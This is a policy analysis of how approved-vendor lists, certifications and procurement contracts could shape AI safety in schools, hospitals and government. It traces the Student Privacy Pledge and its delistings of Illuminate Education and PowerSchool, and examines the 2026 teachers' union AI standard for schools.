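# Approved-vendor lists and AI safety in schools, hospitals and government

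## How an approved list could change what vendors build

An approved list names the products or vendors that an institution's staff may buy or use without a fresh review. Schools, hospitals and government offices use such lists to manage software, a growing share of which is AI. The lists matter for AI safety because vendors that want public customers have a reason to meet the conditions of entry. Those conditions usually concern data, such as where the vendor stores pupils' or patients' records and who can see them. Meeting them doesn't ensure safe model behaviour, meaning what an AI model says or does in response to users. For example, a chatbot could give a child dangerous advice even if every conversation is encrypted. Whether a list can improve model behaviour too depends on what the vendor stands to lose, which depends on how public institutions buy.

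### How a public office buys software

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities to examine how public procurement, the rules governments follow when buying from outside suppliers, handles AI. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves and relied on vendors. For a large purchase, a city typically publishes a request for proposals that sets out what it needs, and vendors answer in writing. In one city, a panel of ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. The city then signs a contract with the winner, often from a standard template, and in some cities the council has to approve it.

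Much AI never goes through this process. Cities let staff buy below a certain price with a government purchasing card, so that scrutiny goes to expensive projects. Free chatbots and cheap subscriptions fall below that threshold. Other purchases "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often with no new terms. One IT director told the researchers that their department struggled to learn of low-cost purchases before colleagues made them.

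The full route does not show the buyer much either. The cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared in use. Vendors did not volunteer basic information, and one team bought a chatbot service without ever discussing with the vendor that it might give false answers. Ordinary software reviews cover things like security, ease of use and fit with existing systems, on the assumption that a program does what its makers programmed it to do. But an AI model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a good demonstration is weak evidence of how it will behave in later use. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes the same mismatch in purchasing requirements, which are the main way public bodies govern their suppliers but fit badly with systems whose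 behaviour is probabilistic.

Schools face the problem on a larger scale and with fewer specialists. According to Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026), most vendors have to sign a pupil data privacy agreement, complete a security questionnaire, and pass the district's legal, privacy and security reviews. None of those steps tests what the product says to a pupil. In one industry report, the average district had access to 3,001 digital tools, too many for any district office to examine carefully, and students and educators used four of them on average.

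A list spares the buyer most of this work, because one review can serve every teacher in a district or every district in a state. The California Student Privacy Alliance, for instance, keeps a searchable database of vendors that have signed a common privacy agreement, so a district need not negotiate its own. *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, goes further and argues for statewide standards for AI. Thousands of districts now bargain separately with vendors that know far more than they do. Shared standards would give districts more leverage and cut vendors' costs by replacing many sets of conditions with one.

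### Lists, certificates and promises

Staff may use any product on an approved list and need permission for anything else, as when a school lists the apps that teachers may install. A barred list names products that staff may not use, as when an office forbids a particular file-sharing program. Anything the office has not thought to bar stays allowed, so a barred list is weak in a market that produces new AI products every week.

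Certification is a statement by a body other than the vendor that a product met stated requirements when that body checked it. The plaque in the lobby of a "green" office building is an example. Self-certification is the vendor's own statement that its product meets the requirements, such as a "dishwasher safe" label on a plate. Buyers accept it without an independent test.

An approved list can rest on vendors' signed agreements or on inspections of their products, and a teacher who looks up a product may not be able to tell which. California's database records that a vendor has signed an agreement, but not that anyone has inspected the product. Enforcement also varies. In December 2025, Chicago's public schools began blocking unapproved third-party AI products from their network, which stops the free downloads and small card purchases that escape review elsewhere.

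### The vendor's calculation

Delisting, the removal of a product or vendor from an approved list, is the threat that gives a list its force. A simple inequality shows when the threat works. Let V be the sales that depend on being listed, p the chance that someone finds a breach and that delisting follows, and c the cost of complying. A vendor that cares only about money complies when

p × V > c.

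Suppose a vendor would lose $10 million in sales (V) if caught breaking the rules, and complying would cost it $200,000 (c). If the chance of being caught (p) is 5%, the expected loss from breaking the rules is $500,000, so the vendor complies. If p is 1%, the expected loss is only $100,000, and ignoring the rules is cheaper. The break-even point is 2%, though the true figure is somewhat higher because V should count lost profit rather than lost sales. A market ten times larger would raise the expected loss as much as a tenfold increase in the chance of being caught, but the people who run a list can usually change only the checking.

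The size of c depends on what the list requires. Signing a statement takes a lawyer a few hours, so nearly every vendor will sign at any value of p. Keeping the promise may cost much more. A vendor that promises safe behaviour towards distressed teenagers has to decide what counts as safe, build tests for it, and retrain the model or add filters. It also has to deal with complaints when the filters block harmless questions, and repeat the tests for each new version. If it rents the model from another company, it can't make some of these changes itself.

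Behaviour is also harder to check, so a requirement about behaviour tends to raise c and lower p. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations, and a single such answer in testing leads to delisting. A checker who runs 100 random conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and a checker who runs 500 has about a 5% chance. The vendor in the example would fix the fault if it expected 500 test conversations but not if it expected 100, so a clause that bans dangerous answers does little if nobody looks for them. Testers who aim at known weak spots do better than random sampling, and complaints from users also raise p.

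A dispute over computers in 2012 shows how V works when p is no longer in doubt. In late June, Apple openly withdrew its products from EPEAT, a registry of electronics that meet environmental criteria, reportedly because its designs were moving away from the requirements. A new MacBook Pro had glued-in batteries. *Apple's EPEAT Tribulations Highlight the Importance of Certifications* (2012), a law firm's newsletter, explains that an executive order required federal agencies to meet at least 95% of their needs for such electronics with registered products. AP (2012) reported that San Francisco, whose rules also required registered computers, had stopped buying Apple's. Within days, Apple called the withdrawal a mistake and returned to the registry.

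San Francisco's own purchases cannot explain Apple's retreat. The city had bought only about $46,000 worth of Apple computers in 2010, according to The Next Web (2012), and one of its officials later said that it was not considering a ban. Apple had more to lose from other public buyers and from consumers, who might never have heard of the registry but would notice a city dropping the brand. Apple returned quickly, but without changing its design. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Stop the presses! Apple admits it made a mistake*, noted that the 39 products Apple had withdrawn came back, and that the MacBook Pro with the glued batteries appeared on the registry with them. If buyers would find a list awkward to use without a major vendor, the people who run it have reason to interpret its rules generously, and a vendor that expects this will take the threat of exclusion less seriously.

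The same four questions apply to every list and certificate, and each bears on the inequality:

1. What does the list require? The answer sets c, and it also settles whether the list touches model behaviour at all.
2. Who checks? If nobody does, p depends on journalists, complaints and luck.
3. What does a vendor lose by removal? This is V. It shrinks when staff can go on using a delisted product, or buy it by another route.
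4. What happens when the product changes? A check describes the version that someone examined, and AI models can change after approval.

### When one buyer's demand reaches other customers

A public buyer's conditions can protect people who never deal with that buyer. If a vendor sells one product to everyone, a change made for schools reaches every household that uses it, unless the vendor can cheaply build a separate edition for schools. Cloud companies already run separate government editions of their services to meet federal security rules. With AI, how far a change spreads depends on how the vendor complies. Vendors can easily add instructions and filters for schools alone, whereas retraining the underlying model changes it for all its users. So a requirement that a vendor can meet with a filter is less likely to spread, even if it works well for pupils.

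The best evidence of such a spillover comes from building policy. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, the rating scheme of the non-profit US Green Building Council. They examined whether private developers in those cities also registered more projects for LEED certification, although the policies did not apply to them.

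Cities that adopt green policies tend to be larger, richer and greener already, so comparing them directly with other cities would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 and matched 26 adopting cities to 180 others with similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a stand-in for green tastes. The adopting cities had 2.1 more private registrations for each year the policy had been in force, an increase of about 30%. Neighbouring cities without their own policy had about 12% more registrations than their matched controls. The number of building professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by 22% in the adopting cities, though the statistical evidence for that result was weaker.

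The researchers then looked at why the policies worked. If the policies had made people more aware of LEED, greener cities should have responded more strongly, but they did not. If they had made green building cheaper in thin markets, small cities should have gained most, but they did not. The remaining explanation is that developers wait for architects and contractors who know the standard, while those professionals wait for developers who want it. When a city commits to LEED for its own buildings, it gives the professionals a reason to train, and they then also work for private clients, including some in neighboring cities.

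The study's matching could balance only what the researchers could measure. When they compared cities before and after adoption, the estimate for the adopting cities was positive but not statistically significant, while the estimate for neighbouring cities was significant. They counted registrations and did not measure energy savings. They also warned against applying the result to markets where government is a small customer, or where buyers gain little directly from the improvement. Green buildings, by contrast, earn higher rents, and government accounted for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair.

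AI fits those conditions unevenly. Schools may be nearly the whole market for a company that sells AI reading tutors but a small fraction of the market for the developer of the underlying general model. The closest parallel to the LEED professionals would be independent testers. Few firms will learn to test how a chatbot behaves with children until somebody has to buy the test. An approved list that requires the test could create a supply of testers that private buyers could also hire.

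Simcoe and Toffel also describe how a standard with a sharp cutoff can do harm by leading suppliers to aim just above the cutoff, including some that would otherwise have done better. An approved list has such a cutoff, since a product is either on it or off it.

### The case for purchasing standards, and what economic models predict

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats purchasing standards as one of four market tools for governing AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. Its main example is the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and whose purchasing rules shape how suppliers design, test and report on their products. The paper also draws a parallel with 510(k) clearance, which allows a medical device to be sold in the US because it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold. An AI company that met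 set risk benchmarks could similarly enter new markets and win contracts more easily.

Both examples make the idea look stronger than it is. The military is often the main customer for what it buys, but no school district or hospital is an AI developer's main customer. Medical devices legally need clearance before they can be sold, so V in that case is the whole American market for the device. The authors concede that compliance costs can shut out small firms, citing an estimate that tripling those costs could turn a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. They also worry about "safety washing", the AI counterpart of greenwashing, and see standardised disclosure as the remedy. They do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

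*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a market in which a general-purpose developer sets a model's initial safety and performance, a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue under a bargain struck in advance. In this model, a weak safety rule that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe. One plausible reason is that the developer has less reason to spend on safety when it knows the specialist must reach the minimum anyway. Stronger standards on both firms act as a commitment and can raise both safety and performance. A weak approved list for schools could likewise reduce safety, because the vendor it binds is often the specialist.

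Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a less pessimistic result with several firms competing to sell products built on one provider's model. Accidents cost these firms money, so each adds to the provider's safety training, and competition drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not repay it for the full benefit. Unlike in the earlier model, a minimum standard does not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition between sellers. However, a standard below what firms already do changes nothing, and a very strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

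Neither model has been fitted to data, and they disagree on the point that matters most for a list aimed at sellers. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, which means that p equals 1 in the inequality above. For a list that accepts vendors' claims without checking them, p is far below 1.

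## The Student Privacy Pledge, 2014 to 2025

For just over ten years, US schools could look up a software vendor on a list that relied on vendors' own promises. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy non-profit, and the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, launched the Student Privacy Pledge in 2014, when many states had no law on how companies should handle students' data. Companies that signed made about a dozen commitments on collecting, keeping, using and sharing students' personal information, none of which covered how AI models behave. For instance, they promised to run a security programme suited to the sensitivity of the data and to give notice when they changed their privacy policies.

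The White House endorsed the pledge in 2015. The pledge had more than 300 signatories by autumn 2016 and 436 around 2020. Nearly 500 companies signed it over its lifetime, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), the notice that closed the programme.

### How a company joined

The Future of Privacy Forum reviewed each company before adding it to the public list of signatories. *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements and Supports Better Privacy*, the Forum's defence of the programme from around 2020, describes the procedure. Staff read the applicant's privacy policy and terms of service to see whether they matched the commitments, and where they didn't, worked with the company until they did. Staff also went through the commitments with the applicant, which sometimes led a company to bring in lawyers or compliance staff who had not been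 involved before. The Forum had received well over 1,000 applications since June 2016, and wrote that nearly every applicant changed its privacy "practices and/or policies" to sign.

If a reading app's policy lets the company share pupils' data with "partners", that "and/or" allows the company to pass the review by deleting the sentence. A reviewer who sees only the policy can't tell whether the sharing has stopped. As the Forum described it, the review compared one set of documents with another and didn't examine companies' systems, so in effect companies certified their own practices.

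Many districts consulted the list of signatories when they reviewed new vendors, and many schools wrote contracts that closely followed the pledge's wording. Schools could still buy from companies that had never signed, so it wasn't strictly an approved list, but it gave busy district offices a quick reason to feel comfortable about a vendor. When the Forum closed the programme, it reminded schools that vetting "has always been more than checking for a pledge".

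### How a promise became enforceable

Signing was voluntary but had legal consequences. Federal law bars unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and states have similar consumer protection laws. By signing, a company told the public that it protected pupils' data in certain ways. If it did otherwise, the statement was misleading, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, or a state attorney general could act on that alone. The Forum argued that regulators would have had a much harder case without the promise. A school that had copied the commitments into its contract could also end the contract and sue for damages if the company broke them.

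Federal enforcement is slow to produce a fine. The FTC typically publishes a complaint together with a proposed order the company has agreed to, takes public comments for 30 days and then votes on a final version. The final order legally binds the company's future conduct, and each later violation can bring a fine of up to $51,744. The fine is therefore for breaking the order, and the original broken promise may have few consequences for the company beyond the work of complying.

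For years nobody knew whether the pledge could be enforced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had filed a complaint with the FTC alleging that Google had violated the pledge, and in 2016 it was still waiting for the agency to act. In August 2022, THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* described the pledge's enforceability as untested.

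### Loopholes and the Forum's defence

The EFF generally liked the pledge's twelve headline commitments, but in 2016 it objected to the definitions behind them. The pledge protected data that a company collected and maintained on an individual level and linked to personally identifiable information, which it did not define. The EFF read this as letting a company keep a pupil's search history if it did not attach a name. The federal definition of that term is wider and includes details that would let someone at the school identify the pupil.

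The other gap was that the pledge covered only services "designed and marketed" for schools, which left out laptops, tablets and anything built for the general public. The complaint about Google depended on how far this exclusion went. The EFF argued that the pledge should apply when a pupil reached a general website through a school account, because only the school's involvement let the company collect that data. The trade body that helped write the pledge disagreed.

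The Forum did not dispute this reading of the scope. It called the belief that the pledge covered all of a signatory's products one of the most common misunderstandings, and said that most state student privacy laws had the same limit. That is a fair defence of the drafting, but it doesn't help a school that misunderstands the scope. By the same reasoning, the pledge would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a teacher opens in class, even if its maker had signed.

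In 2019 the Forum began revising the pledge, drawing on the thousands of privacy policies it had read and some 130 state laws passed since the launch. The 2020 version asked companies to build privacy and security into the design of their products and to give schools resources on using them safely. Ferrari, a legal intern at the EFF and lead author of its 2021 critique, argued that the pledge still gave schools "false assurance". The new definition of student data drew on a California statute that did not define its own key term. It also exempted "de-identified" data without setting a standard for de-identification, so a company might claim the exemption after replacing pupils' names with ID numbers.

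Ferrari also noticed that the original pledge required notice of changes to "consumer privacy policies", while the revision required notice of changes to "educational privacy policies", a term it did not define. Under the revision, a company whose school privacy notice refers readers to its general policy could perhaps change the general policy without telling schools. Both versions of this commitment covered only changes to policies, so neither required a vendor to announce that it had rebuilt its product if the policy stayed the same.

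Against this, the Forum cited two achievements. Companies had rewritten their policies before joining, and lawmakers had followed the pledge's lead. The first claim is credible and has some value, because a clearer policy gives a regulator more to enforce. The second is harder to assess. The Forum listed 19 other states that had enacted a version of California's student privacy law, whose terms resemble the pledge's, but their legislators may have been following California rather than the pledge.

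Neither achievement answers Ferrari's last point, that the Forum apparently had no system for regularly checking whether signatories kept their promises. It relied on complaints. When it received one, staff contacted the company and tried to fix the problem. They preferred this to removal because the pledge would no longer bind the future conduct of a company that left the list. This reasoning is sensible in any single case, but it meant that signatories in general had little reason to fear removal, and the Forum removed none for eight years.

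### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to record attendance, run tests and track pupils' behaviour, and it claimed to serve 17 million students. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* gives the fullest account of the company's data breach. In late December 2021 a hacker got into its cloud storage with the access keys of an employee who had left in April 2018. The hacker stayed for 13 days and copied 787 database backups. The backups were unencrypted and held the records of more than 10.1 million students, including disabilities, disciplinary incidents and whether a child was homeless. Illuminate discovered the intrusion on 8 January 2022, when several of its websites went down.

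The Future of Privacy Forum removed Illuminate Education from the pledge in August 2022, when a data breach at the company was known to have affected about three million students. The Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) explains that when staff asked, Illuminate would not state that it encrypted all student information in storage and in transit. A failure to encrypt would have broken the commitments to maintain a reasonable security programme and, because New York requires encryption, to obey applicable laws. The Forum referred the case to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York.

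California, Connecticut and New York took more than three years to reach a joint settlement of $5.1 million, which they announced on 6 November 2025. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) gives the split: $3.25 million to California, where the breach affected 3 million students; $1.7 million to New York, for 1.7 million students; and $150,000 to Connecticut, for 28,610. That is roughly a dollar per student overall. The Connecticut terms also require risk assessments, penetration tests of the company's systems, and an outside security assessment.

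The FTC announced its own settlement with Illuminate Education in December 2025 and finalised it in June 2026, after EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) and other comments called for stricter limits on the data the company may keep. The terms the FTC listed require the company to delete unneeded data, publish a retention schedule and run a proper security programme, but include no payment.

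The pledge seems to have had little to do with this. New York's education department had opened its investigation in April 2022, four months before the Forum acted. The FTC based its deception claims on Illuminate's privacy policy and its contracts with school districts, and its complaint doesn't mention the pledge. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the state settlement was the first enforcement of both California's and Connecticut's student privacy laws. Those laws had also gone unused for years, but regulators could enforce them without relying on the pledge.

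The case also shows how little a document review could have caught. In 2020 Illuminate promised a New York district that it encrypted student data, and its Colorado contracts named the federal guidance its encryption would follow. Its privacy policy declared an "unwavering commitment to student data privacy". A reviewer comparing these texts with the pledge would have found them excellent. According to the New York attorney general's release, reposted by Dissent (2025) as *Attorney General James and Multistate Coalition Secure $5.1 Million from Illuminate Education*, investigators found no encryption, no proper monitoring, old accounts left open, and data kept after contracts had ended.

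From 2020 Illuminate paid an outside firm to assess its security every year. In January 2020 the firm gave it a "C" and warned about weak passwords and poor control over who could log in. A year later it found that neither problem had been fixed. The results went to Illuminate, and the FTC noted that schools and parents had no way of knowing about the company's shortcomings. If the pledge had required signatories to hand over such assessments, the Forum could have learned of the problems almost two years before the breach, without hiring engineers.

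The FTC also describes encryption and regular access reviews as readily available and relatively low-cost, so by its account c, the vendor's cost of complying, was small. Illuminate still did not comply, which suggests either that it thought the chance of being caught was tiny or that nobody there was weighing the matter at all. In the second case, a threat of delisting has no effect.

### PowerSchool

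PowerSchool, the second company to lose its place, was far larger. Its student information system holds enrolment, grades, attendance and medical details, and the company has claimed 90 of the 100 largest US districts as users. Between 19 and 23 December 2024, a teenager named Matthew Lane used a contractor's stolen login to copy its records. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* reports that the breach affected 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, from about 6,500 of the company's 18,000 customers.

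The Future of Privacy Forum opened a review of PowerSchool in 2025. Public reports indicated that the breached account lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge* says only that this "would potentially violate" the security commitment. PowerSchool did not provide more information within the standard 30-day review period, and the Forum removed it from the Pledge.

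In both cases, the company lost its place after it failed to answer a simple question about its security, such as whether it encrypted everything or whether every administrator needed a second login step. The Forum could have asked every applicant such questions and repeated them each year. It would still have had to trust the answers, but a specific false answer is easier to prosecute than a vague promise of "reasonable" security.

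Texas sued PowerSchool on 3 September 2025 (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Paxton Sues Big Tech Company for Catastrophic Data Breach*, 2025). The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* includes PowerSchool's advertised signature of the pledge among the statements it calls false and misleading, so a state has relied on the pledge much as its founders intended. But the signature is one item in a long list, which also includes the company's privacy statement, its agreements with schools and a speech its chief executive gave at a White House event. Texas also cites a PowerSchool blog post from September 2024, three months before the theft, that recommended multi-factor authentication to schools.

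The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The breach exposed the data of 881,249 Texans, and one of the two state laws in the case sets a penalty of $2,000 to $50,000 per violation. Texas argues first that each person counts as a violation, which would make the minimum about $1.76 billion. Its fallback is to count each of the 1,242 affected schools, for a total between $2.5 million and $62 million. A $1.76 billion penalty would concern any vendor, but even $62 million is modest for a company that a private equity firm bought for $5.6 billion in 2024.

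Other cases continue. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Demands Accountability from PowerSchool over 2024 Data Breach* (2025) announced demands for information on behalf of nearly four million people in that state. Federal class actions were still active in October 2026, according to *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit* (2025), a page by Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

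All these threats come from courts and regulators. The delisting itself had little measurable effect on PowerSchool. A district that keeps its whole pupil register in one system can't easily change vendor when a non-profit removes that vendor from its list. Texas found that the company's blog post advertising its signature was still online in late August 2025, after the pledge had ended.

The PowerSchool case also suggests that outside checks would not have solved everything. The company had advertised certification under the ISO 27000 series, an international family of security standards, and had urged districts to choose vendors with such certificates.

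### Do weak seals attract worse vendors?

A list that lets in careless companies may be useless, or worse than useless if those companies are the keenest to join. Economists call this adverse selection, as when people who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. A careless vendor has more to gain from a badge than a careful one, which can point to its record.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested the idea on privacy seals for websites. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

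A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs they offered and scanned for spyware. The sample was roughly the half million most visited sites.

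| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It also remained, with weaker statistical support, among sites complex enough to offer downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. Sites with the BBBOnLine seal appeared to do better, but that result rests on three bad sites, and the difference was not statistically significant.

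TRUSTe's membership also got worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites behaved in the past as they did when SiteAdvisor visited. His explanation is that well-known early members gave the seal a good name, which later and worse members then used. TRUSTe had little reason to turn them away, since it earned a fee only for sites it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

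TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. The Forum later defended the student pledge in nearly the same words. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, which is a real weakness in the study. The seal's rules did not limit junk mail or bundled adware, so a site could follow every rule and still fail the test. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Teachers could likewise assume that an AI tutor with a privacy badge gives answers that are safe for children.

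An FTC complaint later cast doubt on TRUSTe's account of its own rigour. The complaint alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and the FTC (2015) approved a final order in the case. Any site that missed a recheck could have changed its practices while keeping the seal, a problem known as stale certification.

The pledge differed from TRUSTe in important ways, and two removals among nearly 500 signatories can't show that it attracted worse vendors. Showing that would require a count of breaches among companies that never signed, adjusted for size, because large companies hold more data and draw more attackers. But the pledge did meet the conditions Edelman described, with easy entry, a review of companies' descriptions of themselves and little checking afterwards. His BBBOnLine figures also suggest a risk in making entry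 harder. That programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

### Retirement

The Forum retired the pledge on 25 April 2025, saying that the law had caught up. More than 40 states had passed student privacy laws that applied to vendors whether or not they had signed, and many required a district to have a contract before it shared pupils' records. The Forum kept the list of signatories online only until 31 July 2025. Former signatories are still legally bound by the pledge for data they collected while they were members, but parents now have no official list of those companies.

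The Forum referred vendors to a standard contract, the National Data Privacy Agreement, and to another voluntary pledge, the federal cybersecurity agency's Secure by Design. *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports the response of GoGuardian, which sells software for monitoring pupils and had signed the Student Privacy Pledge. The company said it would keep meeting the Student Privacy Pledge's requirements, which it called standard industry practice, and would remove references to the pledge from its website.

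John Verdi, the Forum's senior vice president for policy, told Mollenkamp that the pledge was not designed for the fast-moving problems AI raises, and that it made more sense to build an approach to AI from scratch. The Forum left that work to others, including the teachers' unions that issued an AI standard for schools in 2026.

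## The teachers' unions' AI standard for schools, 2026

On 9 September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced an agreement with Microsoft that the unions call the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools. New York and Los Angeles had restricted pupils' use of AI a week earlier. Unlike the Student Privacy Pledge, the agreement is a contract from the start, and some of its terms concern how AI products behave.

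Microsoft's agreement is with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training centre in New York City. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reports that the AFT created the Academy in July 2025 through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reported on 10 November that Anthropic had also signed the standard. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said in September that OpenAI was willing to adopt it too, but on 2 December Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, named only Microsoft and Anthropic as adopters. Google, the leading supplier of education technology to US schools, was not among them.

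### The ten principles

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a 31-page contract. A provider has to comply with all ten principles.

| Principle | Main duties of the provider | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | Keep prompts, answers and files out of model training, with a narrow safety exception | Data |
| 2. Data minimization | Collect only what the product needs; avoid tracking, profiling and biometrics unless the school approves | Data |
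| 3. Customer ownership | Never sell data or use it for advertising; delete it within 180 days of a school's request | Data |
| 4. Human oversight | Offer no companion features; limit features that take actions; publish known failings | Behaviour |
| 5. Accountability | Hold outside certificates; report data breaches within 72 hours; fix violations | Mostly data |
| 6. Security | Protect data, restrict staff access, pay for yearly penetration tests | Data |
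| 7. Families | Publish plain-language guides | Information |
| 8. Equity | Make products accessible; test them across groups of pupils; fund an independent study | Behaviour |
| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Give notice of material changes and a way to control them; let schools export data | Both |
| 10. Long-term responsibility | Limit how long data are kept; honour some duties after the contract ends | Data |

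The standard's data terms are far more specific than the pledge's. Student data include the prompts a pupil types, the answers tied to that pupil and anything the product retains between sessions. The training ban covers data the provider collected before signing and continues after the contract ends. The exception lets a provider use school data to detect harms such as self-harm or grooming, and to improve the classifiers that detect them, but not to improve a general model.

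Several failings at Illuminate Education and PowerSchool would have breached the security terms. Providers have to encrypt backups to the same standard as live data, require multi-factor authentication for staff with access to production systems, and close a departing employee's account within 24 hours. Illuminate left its backups unencrypted and a former employee's keys active. Providers also have to send the Academy a summary of each penetration test within 30 days, whereas Illuminate's poor assessments stayed inside the company.

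### What the standard asks of a model's behaviour

Most of the rules on behaviour are in Principle 4. A provider may not offer companion-style features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", simulate friendship, or keep pupils engaged for longer than the task needs. This rules out an AI "friend" sold to schools. It is less clear whether it covers a maths tutor with a warm manner if a lonely pupil becomes attached to it. The company could say it did not design the tutor to foster attachment, and a school would need internal documents to prove otherwise. A rule about what the tutor says when a pupil calls it a best friend would be easier to check, because anyone could test it.

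The limits on actions are much easier to check. Schools must be able to turn off any feature that sends messages, submits work, changes settings or buys things on a pupil's behalf. Pupil features that act outside the provider's own systems, such as an assistant that emails a teacher, must be off until an administrator turns them on. The provider must also limit their permissions, allow human oversight and log every action. A district can check the default on the settings page.

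For dangerous content, the provider must "evaluate risk mitigations" on self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse and violence, including its crisis protocols. The clause sets no minimum result. If a company tests its filter and finds that one suicidal message in twenty gets an ordinary reply, it has carried out the evaluation, and the clause does not require it to publish the figure or hold the product back. The rule on false information is similarly loose. A provider may not build a system to produce content it knows to be false, but ordinary errors do not breach the rule if the provider keeps reasonable safeguards and corrects significant problems.

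Some of the contract's strictest terms prohibit certain uses of AI with "no exceptions", among them automated grading without human review, disciplinary decisions and placement in special education. The contract requires the Academy to teach educators not to use AI in these ways, but it doesn't require the provider to block them. It separately bars the provider from letting a system make decisions about pupils without meaningful human review or prior approval.

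Principle 8 comes closest to requiring independent testing. Within 12 months, a provider has to pay for a peer-reviewed study of how its school products perform for different groups of pupils. The Academy or an academic institution picks the researchers, who control the methods and the publication. The study is about equity and accessibility, so it need not cover dangerous advice. Only the Academy and the AFT can enforce the requirement, and districts cannot rely on it.

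### Testing and model updates

No principle requires anyone outside the company to test what a model says to pupils before a school uses it. Principle 5 requires outside certification for security, privacy and the management of AI. The AI management certificate, ISO 42001, is an international standard for how an organisation runs its AI work, so a company that holds it may still sell a chatbot that gives bad advice. A provider may sign without a required certificate if it is pursuing one and names a target date. Microsoft does not yet hold ISO 42001 for its school products and aims to by 31 December 2027, about two-thirds of the way through the contract's two-year term.

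The Academy requires more of itself before it deploys a product in its own programmes. Under its checklist, its privacy officer reviews content-safety controls, confirms that companion features are unavailable, and repeats much of the review each year. Districts can copy the checklist but don't have to, and reviewing a vendor's evidence does not test the product itself.

Under Principle 9, a provider may not activate new features that involve "material changes to how the AI operates" without notice and a way for the school to manage the settings. Suppose Microsoft replaced the model behind a reading tutor with a newer one that praised pupils more and corrected them less. It is debatable whether that would count as a material change, and Microsoft would be the first to decide. If it did count, Microsoft could give notice by email, in the administrator's portal or on a website. The administrator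 could presumably switch the tutor off but would have no right to stay on the old model, known as version pinning.

The provider must also update its public account of the product's limitations and failure modes after a substantial change, and complete a privacy impact assessment, under its own standard practices, before it activates a material new feature. "Material" includes changed safety functions and other changes likely to raise safety risks. Neither duty requires a new test of the product's behaviour. The Academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but the principles set no notice period for product changes. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

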